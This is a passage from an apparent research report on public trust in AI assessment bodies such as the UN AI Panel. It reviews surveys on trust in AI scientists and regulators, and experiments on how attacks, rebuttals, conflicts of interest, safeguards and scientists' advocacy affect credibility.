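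Comparisons between countries need care. The researchers' checks suggest that the items measure the same four qualities in every country, but not that a given score means the same thing in each. Two countries with averages of 3.4 and 3.7 may differ partly because people use rating scales differently. The results also predate most of the public argument about advanced AI and concern scientists in general. *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists* argues that too much research on trust treats all scientific occupations as the same.

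### How Americans see AI scientists

The objection is well founded for AI. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, used the same 13 items to measure how national samples of American adults viewed climate scientists, AI scientists and scientists in general. They asked 1,538 people about climate scientists in November 2023. They asked about AI scientists and scientists in general in February 2024 (1,555 people) and February 2025 (1,716). Scores run from 1 to 5, with higher scores being more favourable.

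| | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Unbiased in their own area | 2.79 | 3.24 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Gap between liberals and conservatives, all items | 0.28 | 0.85 | 1.32 |

Americans think AI scientists are nearly as competent as other scientists but much less trustworthy. They gave their lowest score to the item on unintended consequences. Overall, these views barely changed between 2024 and 2025, although many more people began using AI.

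These scores may not carry over to the people who write a risk assessment. Some respondents were probably thinking of people who build AI products, and a researcher who warns about unintended consequences might score better on that item than one who seems to cause them. But Yoshua Bengio and many of his co-authors are AI scientists too, and a critic could easily group them with the companies.

The last row of the table is better news for assessors, because it shows only a small ideological gap for AI. Liberals rated all three groups more highly than conservatives did, but ideology accounted for about 2% of the variation in views of AI scientists in 2025, compared with 31% for climate scientists. Critics of the climate emails had a large audience that was already inclined to distrust the people who wrote them, whereas critics of an AI panel in early 2025 would have found no such audience in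 either party. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* quotes Dror Walter, the lead author, as saying that AI had not become politicised in the United States, "at least not yet".

A later survey had similar results. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 American adults online in October 2025. Nearly equal shares of Democrats (49%), independents (50%) and Republicans (47%) rated AI in the top two categories of risk to society. Partisans did differ over whether they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, so a dispute over an AI panel could become partisan even if a dispute over AI itself had not.

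### Whom people trust to regulate AI

Pollsters have also asked whom people trust to regulate AI. Regulating AI differs from assessing it, but the answers give some idea of how people see the institutions behind an assessment.

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted various powers to regulate AI effectively. It surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025 and ran two separate surveys in the United States, according to IT-Online. The figures below are medians, so half the countries had a higher share and half a lower one. The row on people's own countries comes from Pew's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*, and the others come from its *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025).

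| Regulator | Trust | Do not trust |
|---|---|---|
| Their own country | 55% | 32% |
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

Trust in people's own countries varied widely around the median, from 89% in India to 22% in Greece. About two-thirds or more of people in Indonesia, Israel, Germany, the Netherlands, Australia and South Africa trusted their country. In the United States, 44% had "a lot of" or "some" trust, while 47% had "not too much" or none, according to Futurism's *Désabusé et Méfiant*.

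Partisanship partly explains how much people trust their own country to regulate AI. In most of the countries surveyed, supporters of the governing party trusted their country more than other people did. In the United States, with a Republican president in office, 54% of Republicans trusted their country to do this, compared with 36% of Democrats. People's feelings about AI also matter. Greeks who were mainly excited about AI were 35 percentage points more likely to trust their country to regulate it than those who were mainly concerned.

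Small differences between surveys can produce very different numbers. The *AI Index*, an annual report by the AI research institute Stanford HAI, reports that only 31% of Americans trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly, according to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua. That was the lowest share of any country in that comparison, where the average was 54%. Anyone who quotes a single percentage for trust on AI should therefore say who ran the survey and how it worded the question.

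The European Union is the only international body on Pew's list. People trusted it almost as much as their own governments, and even in countries outside the EU a median of 48% trusted it. This suggests that people don't reject a regulator just because it belongs to several countries, though the EU is a rich and familiar organisation with powers that the UN AI Panel lacks.

In *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, Li (2026) ran parallel surveys in the United States and China and found that people in each country trusted their own government most and the rival government least, with international organisations in between. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) found that Americans preferred multinational bodies and partnerships between governments and companies, although the same respondents had rated American dominance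 in AI as very important. These findings are compatible, because a person may trust the US government more than any other single actor and still prefer an arrangement in which several parties watch one another.

Li's result is the more worrying for the UN AI Panel, which has to include experts from rival powers. Critics in the United States or China could discredit a finding with some readers by tying it to the other country. A country's technical strength would not necessarily make readers trust findings tied to it. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* describes a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the consultancy Public First. Clear majorities in 11 of the countries thought China was ahead of the United States in AI, but China was not the country people trusted most.

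GlobeScan's *Trust in Crisis* (2026) reports a notable fall in general trust in the United Nations between 2024 and 2025. Trust in science, non-governmental organisations, national governments and companies also fell. Science and non-governmental organisations still ranked above governments and business, and global companies were among the least trusted. The survey question was not about AI, but the ranking suggests that the public would trust the UN panel's members more if they were described as "scientists" or "United Nations experts" than as "people from technology companies". "Scientists" would be the better of the first two labels if the public trusts the UN less than science.

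### The gap between experts and the public

AI experts are far more likely than the public to expect good from AI, by 56% to 17% in Pew's figures. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also describes wide gaps between the two groups on employment, the economy and healthcare.

Experts may have a better idea of what AI can do for medicine, but they are also more likely to have careers that benefit from its success, and either could explain the difference. Either way, a panel chosen for expertise will probably contain more optimists than a random group of citizens. Cologna and colleagues note that people are more inclined to trust scientists whose values seem to match their own, and "share my values" was among the items on which Americans marked AI scientists down most. A critic could therefore be right that the experts think differently from the public, even without finding any misconduct.

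The public also has grounds to feel left out. Infobae reports that the AI100 panel, which Stanford University convenes every five years to review the state of AI, complained that billions of people are already affected by AI but have had almost no say in its development. This complaint is about legitimacy, so making scientific assessments more accurate would not resolve it.

A suspected bias gives people reason to doubt only the findings it would favour, so the gap should do less harm to warnings than to reassurance. Eom and colleagues' data are consistent with this. Among respondents who granted science the least authority, 53% put AI in the top two categories of risk to society, compared with 48% of those who granted it the most. The groups differed more on benefits, with 18% of the first and 37% of the second expecting AI to be highly beneficial to society.

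So people who distrust science may well agree with a panel's account of the risks, though perhaps not because the panel said so. They will probably be harder to convince of the opportunities, which the UN AI Panel must also assess. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* reports that 41% of US respondents thought federal rules on AI would not go far enough, while 27% thought they would go too far. A panel that seemed unconcerned about AI would disappoint the larger group.

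### Awareness of the two AI assessments

No published survey appears to name either the International AI Safety Report or the UN AI Panel, so nobody knows what share of any country's public has heard of them or trusts them.

Probably only a small share of people have heard of either AI assessment. Only 29% of Americans said they had heard of the climate emails, even though major newspapers and television news across the United States covered them. Neither AI assessment has had a scandal on that scale. A poll could measure how many people recognise the assessments, but some people claim to recognise any official-sounding name. Including an invented panel in the list would show how many do.

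Until someone runs such a survey, anyone estimating trust in the two assessments has to rely on answers about scientists, regulators and the UN.

The AI panels' obscurity could make an attack on them more or less damaging. Most people will never hear of a dispute over a panel's procedures, but for those who do, the accusation may be the first thing they learn about the panel. About 83% of Americans trusted climate scientists before the scientists' emails became public, and the AI panels may have no comparable trust to draw on.

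## Experiments on what attacks do to belief

Unlike the polls on the climate emails, experiments can isolate the effect of an attack. Researchers decide who reads the attack, usually at random, so the groups should otherwise be alike and the attack probably caused any clear difference in their answers.

### Attacks on scientists and on their evidence

Critics of the IPCC and IARC mixed complaints about the research with complaints about the people who assessed it. Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) separated the two kinds of complaint in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*. They gave 439 students at five American colleges a list of scientific claims, each attributed to a named researcher. One claim, attributed to a Dr Martinez at the University of Oklahoma, was that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some kinds of cancer. Barnes and colleagues invented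 some of the claims and chose others that the students were unlikely to know, so that nobody would start with a firm opinion.

Each student read 24 claims, half of which were there only to disguise the purpose of the study. Of the other 12, six stood alone and six came with a sentence containing an attack. Every student saw each of the six types of attack once, and eight versions of the questionnaire paired the attacks with different claims. Students rated each claim from 1 (strongly favour) to 6 (strongly oppose), and were told to judge whether it was true, not whether they liked the researcher. The effect of an attack was the difference between the ratings of a claim with the attack and the average rating of the same claim on its own.

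Barnes and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 199 American adults aged 23 to 83, from 39 states. The table gives the average fall in support on the six-point scale, with Cohen's *d* in brackets. Cohen's *d* is the fall divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers were spread. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

| Attack | What readers learned in the foot powder example | Students | Adults |
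|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed evidence | The study had no control group | 0.63 (0.44) | 0.57 (0.39) |
| Fraud in this study | An ethics committee found fabricated data in it | 0.70 (0.51) | 0.67 (0.50) |
| Fraud in earlier work | The committee found fabricated data in an earlier paper | 0.79 (0.58) | 0.93 (0.65) |
| Conflict of interest | The powder's maker had paid him as a consultant for over eight years | 0.59 (0.41) | 0.83 (0.58) |
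| Poor education | His university had a reputation for very low standards | 0.07 (0.05) | 0.07 (0.06) |
| Sloppiness | Many researchers in his field thought him sloppy | 0.15 (0.11) | 0.12 (0.08) |

A conflict of interest damaged belief about as much as a flaw in the evidence. In both groups, the differences among the four most damaging attacks could all be due to chance. The four may still differ in their effects, and among the adults the financial tie may well have been somewhat more damaging than the missing control group.

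The researchers had expected fraud in the study itself to do the most damage, because it discredits both the scientist and the data, and a flaw in the evidence to come next. Instead, fraud in unrelated earlier work was about as harmful as either. They suggest that one serious charge may destroy most of a reader's trust, leaving little for a further charge to destroy. If so, a campaign of repeated accusations gains less from each new one.

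Charges of incompetence had no detectable effect. Barnes and colleagues suggest that attacks on a scientist's ability may matter less than attacks on honesty or motives. This is consistent with the surveys, in which people around the world are surer that scientists are qualified than that they are honest. But the charges in the experiment were not equally strong. An official committee had established the fraud, while the sloppiness was only the opinion of unnamed colleagues, and Dr Martinez's post at the University of Oklahoma may have reassured readers about his degree. A specific, well-documented charge of incompetence might do more harm.

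In every financial tie in the experiment, the payer stood to benefit from the claim. For example, the foot powder's maker paid the man who said it prevented cancer, so readers had a sound reason to discount what he said. It is unclear whether they would also discount a warning from someone whose employer would have preferred silence, as may be true of an AI company's employee who signs a report about the dangers of AI.

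It is also unclear whether readers discounted the claims too much. One claim had an average rating of 3.03 when it stood alone, slightly on the favourable side of the scale's midpoint of 3.5. A loss of support as large as the one the conflict of interest caused among adults would move the rating to 3.86, slightly on the opposing side. That would be an overreaction if readers had started out neutral, but they may have doubted the claim before they heard that any scientist believed it, and nobody asked them about their earlier views.

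The conditions were close to ideal for an attacker. Participants knew nothing about the subject or the scientist. The charge was stated as fact, with no critic whose motives they could question, and nobody replied to it. In real disputes readers usually know something about the subject, and often about the critic too. The 2009 emails divided Americans sharply by ideology, whereas in this experiment age, sex, education, income and knowledge of science made no significant difference to the adults' reactions. The researchers did not ask about politics, though people have few political reasons to defend or reject a claim about foot powder. Most people know as little about the members of the AI panels as these participants knew about Dr Martinez, and American views of AI scientists depend only slightly on ideology. In those respects the experiment may be a better guide to AI than to climate change.

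Other experts may react differently. Barnes and colleagues mention an earlier survey in which scientists rated a researcher's methods as much more important to credibility than the source of funding. Such ratings are imperfect evidence, because people do not always know what influences them. But scientists can judge methods for themselves, so they have less need for clues about motives.

### Criticism of international organisations

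Critics of an assessment body often speak for a government. Dellmuth and Tallberg (2020), in *Elite Communication and the Popular Legitimacy of International Organizations*, tested how this kind of criticism affects confidence in five international institutions: the United Nations, the European Union, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). The polling company YouGov interviewed 9,673 people for the study in January 2015, split almost equally among Germany, Britain and the United States.

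Respondents rated their confidence in an organisation from 0 to 10. A control group answered only this question, while the others first read one sentence of praise or criticism. The sentence attributed the opinion to the respondent's own government, to most civil society organisations (such as campaign groups and charities) or to the international organisation itself. It concerned either procedure, meaning how democratic the organisation was, or performance, meaning how well it dealt with its problems. In one of the twelve versions, people read that their government criticised the organisation "for being highly undemocratic".

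Criticism lowered confidence by an average of 0.28 points and praise raised it by 0.24. The average would fall by 0.28 if one reader in ten lost almost three points and the rest did not change. That fall is about 3% of the scale's range, whereas the conflict of interest in the foot powder experiment moved adults' answers by about 17% of that experiment's scale. The scales measure different things, so the comparison is rough. But there are good reasons to expect a smaller effect here, because about 95% of people in the three countries had heard of the UN and the survey warned respondents that the sentences were statements and not facts.

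Complaints about procedure did as much damage as complaints about performance, which suggests that a critic can reduce confidence in an organisation without disputing anything it has achieved. However, the procedural complaint was always about democracy, and few people expect a scientific panel to be democratic in the way they might expect of the EU. Accusing a panel of ignoring its reviewers could do more harm than a complaint about democracy, or less.

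The source of the criticism had a less consistent effect. Dellmuth and Tallberg had predicted that civil society organisations would be more persuasive critics than governments because they have less at stake, but the two were about equally persuasive overall. The table shows where criticism from each caused a statistically significant loss of confidence.

| Who criticised the organisation | Where confidence clearly fell |
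|---|---|
| Civil society organisations | UN, NAFTA |
| The respondent's own government | WTO, EU |
| The organisation itself | UN, EU, IMF, WTO |

The gaps in the table are weak evidence that a critic had no influence, because splitting the sample by critic and organisation leaves much smaller groups. The effects also did not differ significantly in size between organisations. The article's abstract lists NAFTA among the organisations most open to influence and the UN among the least, but its detailed results show the reverse.

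Confidence in an organisation fell when people read that it admitted to being undemocratic or doing a bad job, but did not clearly rise when they read that it prided itself on its record. Respondents read a sweeping confession of failure, which is very different from the correction of one paragraph, so the result does not show that the IPCC was wise to avoid admitting its glacier error. Only experiments on corrections can show how corrections affect confidence.

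Results also varied between countries. In Germany, criticism lowered confidence but praise had no effect. In Britain, criticism from civil society organisations did not lower confidence. In the United States, fewer messages had a clear effect, and the government was more persuasive than either of the other sources.

A government's criticism significantly lowered confidence only among people who identified with a governing party, and the effect was larger among those who trusted the government more. People who knew more about politics were no less susceptible.

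### When the organisation answers back

Respondents in that experiment read either an attack or a defence, but not both. Large organisations usually answer criticism, so Ghassim (2024) tested the two together in *Effects of Self-Legitimation and Delegitimation on Public Attitudes toward International Organizations*. He surveyed more than 32,000 people in 2021 in Australia, Canada, Colombia, Egypt, France, Hungary, Indonesia, Kenya, South Korea and Turkey. They read about the UN, the World Bank or WHO. The attacks were criticism by governments and protests by citizens, and the defences were public statements and reforms by the organisation.

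The attacks had limited success, which varied by organisation. The defences generally neutralised the attacks, but on their own they did not raise public support, and neither had self-praise in the earlier experiment.

Ghassim had publicly registered a different prediction before he collected the data. He explained his reasoning in his chapter of *Legitimation and Delegitimation in Global Governance* (Bexell, Jönsson and Uhlin, 2022). An organisation knows a great deal about itself but has an obvious interest in looking good, so he expected people to give its claims little weight. Criticism from a more credible source should therefore lower confidence even when the organisation replied. He is unlikely to have shaped the analysis to produce a result that contradicted his own prediction.

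He had also considered that a reply might work without persuading anyone, since a dispute between a critic and an organisation may confuse people enough that they keep their existing opinion. This would help a familiar body such as WHO more than the UN AI Panel, because people who first hear of the panel from its critics have no earlier opinion of it to keep.

A reply can only help if people see it. In 1996, Wall Street Journal readers, who saw only shortened replies from Santer and his colleagues, were more like the participants who read about Dr Martinez than those in the ten-country survey. IARC's practice of replying to press reports within a day therefore seems sensible, as long as journalists include the reply in the stories people read.

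### When a government attacks a scientific panel

The American government has criticised the procedure and mandate of the UN AI Panel. If people respond to a scientific panel as they did to the organisations in these experiments, this criticism should slightly reduce confidence in the panel among Americans who support the government and have little effect on others. Even a small drop could matter politically, because the government is most likely to listen to its supporters. It could also begin to divide Americans by party over AI assessments.

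It is uncertain whether the same criticism would influence people abroad. Dellmuth and Tallberg tested only how people respond to their own government's views, and a German who hears American criticism of the UN may be indifferent or even sympathize with the UN. Neither their experiment nor the ten-country survey included China.

Praise from others offers the panel some protection. Favourable messages from civil society organisations raised confidence in international organisations by 0.36 points, and favourable messages from either civil society organisations or governments could raise confidence in the UN. National science academies might do the same for an AI assessment, though these experiments did not test them. The panel's co-chairs would then do better to let outsiders vouch for it than to praise it themselves.

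A government can also ignore a body's advice without attacking it. Kobayashi and Heinrich (2025) ran survey experiments in the United States and Britain about governments considering travel bans against WHO guidance during a disease outbreak. They argue that such guidance often fails to reach the public unless opposition parties draw attention to it. Opposition criticism could reduce support for a ban, but only to a limited extent. An AI panel might gain publicity this way, but voters might then associate its findings with one party.

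All these studies of organisations concern legitimacy more than credibility. Respondents said how much confidence they had in the UN or WHO, not whether they believed something it had reported. A person may dislike the UN and still accept its panel's account of what an AI system did in a test. An attack could therefore reduce belief in a panel's findings less than it reduces confidence in the institution, or more if it also concerns the experts' honesty.

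### Rebutting a claim or exposing a trick

In six online experiments with 1,773 German and American participants, psychologists in Germany compared two ways of replying to people who reject the science on an issue. Five experiments were about vaccination and one was about action on climate change. Participants listened to or read an interview with such a person, then received no reply, a reply about the facts, a reply that exposed the speaker's technique, or both kinds together.

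In one example, the speaker says nobody should have to accept a vaccine until it is 100% safe. A factual reply describes the vaccine's safety record and how laboratories check each batch. A reply about technique points out that the speaker has set an impossible standard, because no medical product is completely safe. The psychologists listed four other common techniques: citing fake experts, selecting convenient evidence, alleging conspiracies, and misrepresenting the facts or using false logic.

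Not replying had the worst results. Averaged over all conditions, the debates reduced support for vaccination or climate action by 0.32 standard deviations and people's intention to act by 0.21. The next table shows, in standard deviations, how much of the loss each kind of reply prevented.

| Reply | Loss of support prevented | Loss of intention prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Exposing the technique | 0.31 | 0.31 |

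Using both kinds of reply brought no clear further benefit. These figures and the averages above come from different comparisons, so they can't be divided to find the share of the damage repaired. In most of the experiments, people were still less favourable after the debate than before it, even when someone had answered the speaker. The psychologists concluded that an advocate of the science should refuse to take part in a debate if refusing would cancel it.

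The psychologists found no sign that replies backfired, even among people inclined to reject the science. When nobody replied, support fell more among American conservatives and people who already doubted vaccines, and in several comparisons these groups also benefited more from a reply. The experiments were not designed to test such differences, so these patterns are only suggestive. The psychologists also looked for why replies worked, for example whether the speaker's arguments seemed weaker afterwards, but did not find a reason.

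The distinction between facts and technique applies to some attacks on assessment bodies. For example, Santer could answer the Global Climate Coalition's complaint about chapter 8 by supplying the missing context, or by explaining how selective quotation makes ordinary editing look like censorship. These results suggest that either reply should have helped and that he did not need both.

The experiments are an imperfect guide to such cases for two reasons. First, the speaker in the published example attacks a vaccine rather than the scientists, and it may be harder to repair the damage from an accusation against a person than from a false claim about a product. Second, the speaker is wrong, whereas the IPCC's critics had found a real mistake in what it said about glaciers, and accusing them of trickery would have hurt the IPCC badly.

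A body can also act before an attack by warning people about a misleading argument or technique and explaining what is wrong with it, so that they recognise it when they meet it. Psychologists call this inoculation. Earlier experiments indicated that exposing a technique beforehand can weaken its influence. The approach suits assessment bodies because many attacks on them are predictable. Monsanto planned its outcry over the glyphosate decision weeks ahead, and both the IPCC and IARC have faced accusations about late changes to a draft.

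When the UN AI Panel publishes a draft, it could explain that the text will change after review and where readers can find a record of the changes. A more aggressive warning, that critics will try to smear the panel, could lead people to dismiss accurate charges along with false ones. A body with something to hide could also use that warning just as easily.

### From experiments to real disputes

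Most participants encountered an attack only once and answered questions immediately afterward. Real critics often repeat their charges, as Seitz did in 1996 and bloggers did for years after the release of the climate emails. Repetition might deepen the damage, or people might stop paying attention. The harm from an attack and the benefit of a reply could both fade over time. The psychologists who tested rebuttals took their final measurements immediately after the debate, so their results do not show how long the benefit lasted.

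Experiments also ensure that everyone in a group sees the attack, whereas only about a quarter of Americans followed the story of the climate emails even a little. In the foot powder experiment, the conflict of interest lowered adults' belief by an average of 0.83 points on the six-point scale. If only a quarter of the public heard an equally damaging charge, the average fall would be about 0.2 points. People who choose to read about a scandal may also be more receptive to it than people who read about it at a researcher's request.

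What people tell a researcher can differ from what they do. Barnes and colleagues had some evidence on this from an earlier study, in which attitudes measured the same way matched the prescription drug participants chose. The rebuttal experiments recorded whether people intended to have a vaccine, not whether they had it. None of the studies followed ministers or officials to see whether they used an assessment, which is the kind of acceptance governments had in mind when they set up the AI panels.

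The biggest difference from the UN AI Panel's situation is that Dr Martinez was the only source for his claim, so doubting him meant doubting everything readers had been told. A paid tie involving one of the panel's 40 members should matter far less, unless readers assume the other members are like the suspect one. The studies of organisations do not show how readers would respond, because they measured confidence in large political institutions rather than belief in a scientific finding.

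To test how attacks affect belief, researchers could show people an AI panel's finding about a specific risk, followed by an attack on an ordinary member, the chair or the panel's procedure. Half of each group would also see a reply to the attack. Participants would say how likely they think the risk is before reading the finding, after the attack and again a month later. Comparing the later answers with the first would show whether people had merely stopped relying on the panel or had begun to treat its warning as a reason to feel safe.

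## Experiments on which features protect an assessment

An assessment body can choose its partners, set rules on conflicts of interest and decide how to report disagreement. Researchers have tested choices like these by describing imaginary scientists or research projects and changing one detail at a time. The experiments below dealt with food, climate change and other subjects, not AI, so how far each result applies to an AI panel is partly a matter of judgement.

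### Company participation

Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017), in *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, measured how much trust a research project loses when a company takes part. They told 526 American adults about a planned study of whether small amounts of trans fats are bad for health. Each participant read that the study would be run and paid for by one of the 15 possible combinations of four organisations: the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a non-profit group.

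Participants then rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with statements about the partners, for example that they would "hide important findings" that didn't suit them. The researchers called the average a measure of perceived fairness. It mostly reflects legitimacy, but it also reflects some credibility because one statement was that the partners would use the best available evidence. Three more statements measured acceptance, for example whether participants would change their diet because of the results.

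Including Kellogg's lowered perceived fairness by 0.92 points. All eight combinations with the company scored below all seven without it. In a second experiment, 627 people read about research into the health benefits of new genetically modified grains, and including Kellogg's lowered perceived fairness by 0.73 points. Acceptance also fell, apparently because people thought the research was less fair.

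A third group of 222 people gave their opinions in their own words. When Kellogg's took part, 77% made a negative comment, compared with 28% when it did not. One person wrote that the company's vested interest would make the results "completely invalid in my eyes".

An AI panel would probably lose less trust than this. Kellogg's was one of at most four partners and helped pay for the research, whereas company staff are a small minority on the UN AI Panel. But the researchers picked Kellogg's because students in a trial survey had viewed it more favourably than similar companies, so a less popular company might reduce trust more.

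Participants also gave their ratings before the research had produced any results. They may have expected Kellogg's to play down the dangers of trans fats, but they were not asked what they would think if the project announced that trans fats were dangerous. Therefore, neither these experiments nor the one on the foot powder shows how people treat a warning that goes against a company's interests.

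### Safeguards against conflicts of interest

Some of the same researchers went on to test whether safeguards could win back the lost trust. Besley, Zahry and colleagues (2019), in *Conflict of Interest Mitigation Procedures May Have Little Influence*, used the trans fat project again and described three safeguards:

- A contract would keep the other partners at arm's length and give university scientists sole control over the design, interpretation and publication of the study.
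- An independent board, with members from government, industry, non-profit groups and other universities, would advise on the study.
- The researchers would publish all their data and analyses at the end.

Every participant first read that critics had blamed conflicts of interest for faulty research on trans fats, so the experiments come fairly close to the situation of a body already under attack.

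In the first experiment, with 1,263 people, adding Kellogg's lowered perceived fairness by 1.0 to 1.3 points. The safeguards restored much less than that. The second experiment had 1,076 participants, but its column in the table covers only the 608 who read about a partnership between Purdue and Kellogg's.

| Safeguard | Gain in first experiment | Gain in second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Arm's-length contract | 0.42 | 0.43 |
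| Independent advisory board | 0.28 | 0.16 (may be chance) |
| Open data | 0.17 (may be chance) | 0.72 |

The results for the board and for open data differ too much between the experiments to support a ranking of the safeguards, and the researchers advise against making one.

In the second experiment, adding more safeguards after the first made little difference. A partnership between Purdue and Kellogg's scored 4.45 without any safeguard, while one between Purdue and the Union of Concerned Scientists scored 5.81. With one safeguard, the Kellogg's partnership averaged 4.86, which closed about 30% of the gap. With all three, it scored 5.01, but the further gain could be due to chance.

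These results will disappoint anyone who hopes that a strict policy will satisfy the public, but participants read only a few sentences about each safeguard and could not check whether it worked. Journalists and other scientists can look at the contract or reanalyse the data, and the public may later hear what they find. A safeguard that keeps errors out of a report is also worth having even if most people never notice it.

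The pattern should carry over to AI reasonably well. The researchers chose trans fats because the subject was not politically divisive, and they expected safeguards to have less effect on a divisive one. The results would therefore become a less reliable guide to AI if American opinion on it split along party lines.

### Disclosure on its own

The simplest safeguard is to disclose a conflict of interest and do nothing else. Besley and colleagues summarise earlier experiments on disclosure, mostly in medicine. Readers who learned that industry had paid for a study rated its quality lower and trusted the researchers less than readers who did not. Larger payments reduced trust more. Disclosure affected behaviour less than opinion. Patients who knew of a conflict of interest were not much less likely to join a clinical trial.

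Those experiments compared readers who were told of a tie with readers who never found out, so they don't show that an assessment body should keep quiet about its ties. A body that hides a tie risks having a critic reveal it, as journalists did with the influenza advisers in 2010. To measure whether disclosure protects a body, an experiment would have to compare a tie that the body declared with the same tie exposed by an opponent.

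Disclosure can do harm even when everyone is honest. Besley and colleagues also mention research in which experts gave worse advice when they had to disclose their interests.

Expert readers may give too little weight to conflict-of-interest disclosures. In a study of scientists who review journal articles, such disclosures did not change the reviewers' recommendations, according to Lab Manager's *Study*. Most reviewers strongly believed that they could correct for a bias once they knew of it, but nobody had given them guidance on how. Reviewers of an AI assessment would need instructions on what to check when an author works for the company whose tests the chapter discusses.

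### Members who take a public position

Experts who assess a risk often have opinions about what governments should do. In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested whether a climate scientist loses credibility by voicing such opinions. One of the researchers described the experiment in an article for The Conversation, *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. More than 1,200 American adults read a biography of a fictional Dr Dave Wilson and one Facebook post in which he promoted an interview about his work.

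Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* describes an experiment that tested six levels of advocacy by a scientist, Dr Wilson. They ranged from reporting that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere had passed 400 parts per million to recommending specific policies. People found him about as credible when he called for action on climate change, or for lower emissions from coal-fired power stations, as when he stuck to the evidence. His credibility fell slightly, and only when he argued for more nuclear power. The reputation of scientists in general did not noticeably suffer.

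The experiment had roughly 200 people for each version, so it could have missed a small effect. But its main result is consistent with that of a larger experiment. Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017), in *Controversy matters*, asked 2,453 American adults about a scientist who discussed flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. The scientist either gave only information or also backed a solution, which was controversial in some versions and uncontroversial in others.

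A controversial proposal lowered a scientist's credibility by 0.38 points when the subject was flu, but raised it by 0.26 when the subject was severe weather. For climate change the difference was 0.01. These revised figures come from a *Correction* (2019), which the researchers issued after finding errors in their data. People's reactions depended partly on whether they thought the scientist wanted to serve the public or to persuade it. Credibility therefore seems to depend more on what a scientist proposes, and why people think he is proposing it, than on whether he proposes anything.

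*Politicized Scientists* (Alabrese, Capozza and Garg, 2025), a University of Nottingham working paper, seems to contradict this. In its experiment, 1,704 Americans saw five fictional academics, each with a Twitter biography and a real tweet, and rated each one's credibility from 0 to 10. One academic was politically neutral and the others appeared to be moderate or strong supporters of a party. The table shows the change from the neutral academic's rating.

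| The academic appeared to be | All respondents | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| A moderate Democrat | −7% | Similar | −16% |
| A strong Democrat | −11% | Similar | −26% |
| A moderate Republican | −9% | −18% | +3% |
| A strong Republican | −39% | −60% | −12% |

The researchers repeated the experiment with 2,000 other people and got almost the same results. They also tried a shorter version on 135 journalists, 62% of whom were liberals. The journalists rated a strong Republican 33% less credible than a neutral academic and a strong Democrat 5% less credible, though the 5% difference could be due to chance.

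The two sets of results are compatible because Dr Wilson supported policies, while the academics on Twitter revealed which party they sided with. Participants rated all of Dr Wilson's posts as more scientific than political, but most people who looked at the Twitter profiles could identify the academic's politics. Conservatives found Dr Wilson less credible than others did even when he advocated nothing, so advocacy may have had little room to lower his credibility with them further.

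The format may have contributed. Dr Wilson's readers each saw one post, while the Twitter profiles came in sets of five, which makes differences between them easier to notice. But the format cannot be the whole explanation, because Alabrese and colleagues also ran a test in which each person saw only one economist.

That test is the most relevant one for an assessment body, because a panel can forbid its members to campaign for a party but cannot avoid publishing findings that suit one party better than another. Some economists posted about uncontroversial theory, and others about new research showing that certain policies harmed migrants' health. Republicans found the second group 12% less credible than the first, and Democrats found it 8.6% more credible, although these economists had not declared any political allegiance.

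Alabrese and colleagues surveyed 128 scientists, who generally thought it acceptable to express political opinions on subjects they studied but not on others. In the main experiment, however, academics whose discipline matched the topic of their tweet were judged no more credible than other academics.

Hyde (2026), in *Science Shouldn't Be Political*, concludes that scientists should generally avoid political involvement, except in rare cases where science gains more than it loses in trust. His evidence, which comes from experiments and the journal Nature's endorsements of presidential candidates, supports his advice about parties and elections better than it supports a ban on recommending policies. Reynolds (2024), in *Does climate activism undermine scientific credibility?*, reports a study in which students did not think less of researchers who joined climate protests, which is some evidence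 that protest is harmless before a friendly audience.

The results suggest that a panel member who calls for stricter AI safety tests will lose little credibility with Americans as long as such tests are not a partisan issue. The loss could be greater than in the experiments, because the UN AI Panel must produce reports that do not prescribe policy, and critics could present a member's campaigning as a breach of that commitment. Dr Wilson had never promised to be neutral, and none of these studies tested such an accusation. Advocacy by a chair, such as Yoshua Bengio, would probably matter more than an ordinary member's, because readers may assume a chair speaks for everyone.

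### Agreement and dissent

Anderson advised citizens to look for a consensus among trustworthy experts. In *Learning from and about scientists*, Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024) examined what people infer when told of one. They asked a nationally representative sample of 2,545 Americans to imagine that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed that people were causing climate change. At each level, participants rated their own belief from 0 to 100. They also rated the skill and bias of the scientists who agreed and of those who dissented.

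In the group of 847 people who received no other information, each extra percentage point of agreement raised belief by an average of 0.24 points, so a rise from 75% to 97% would add about five points. The pattern was broadly similar among Democrats and Republicans, although they started from very different levels of belief.

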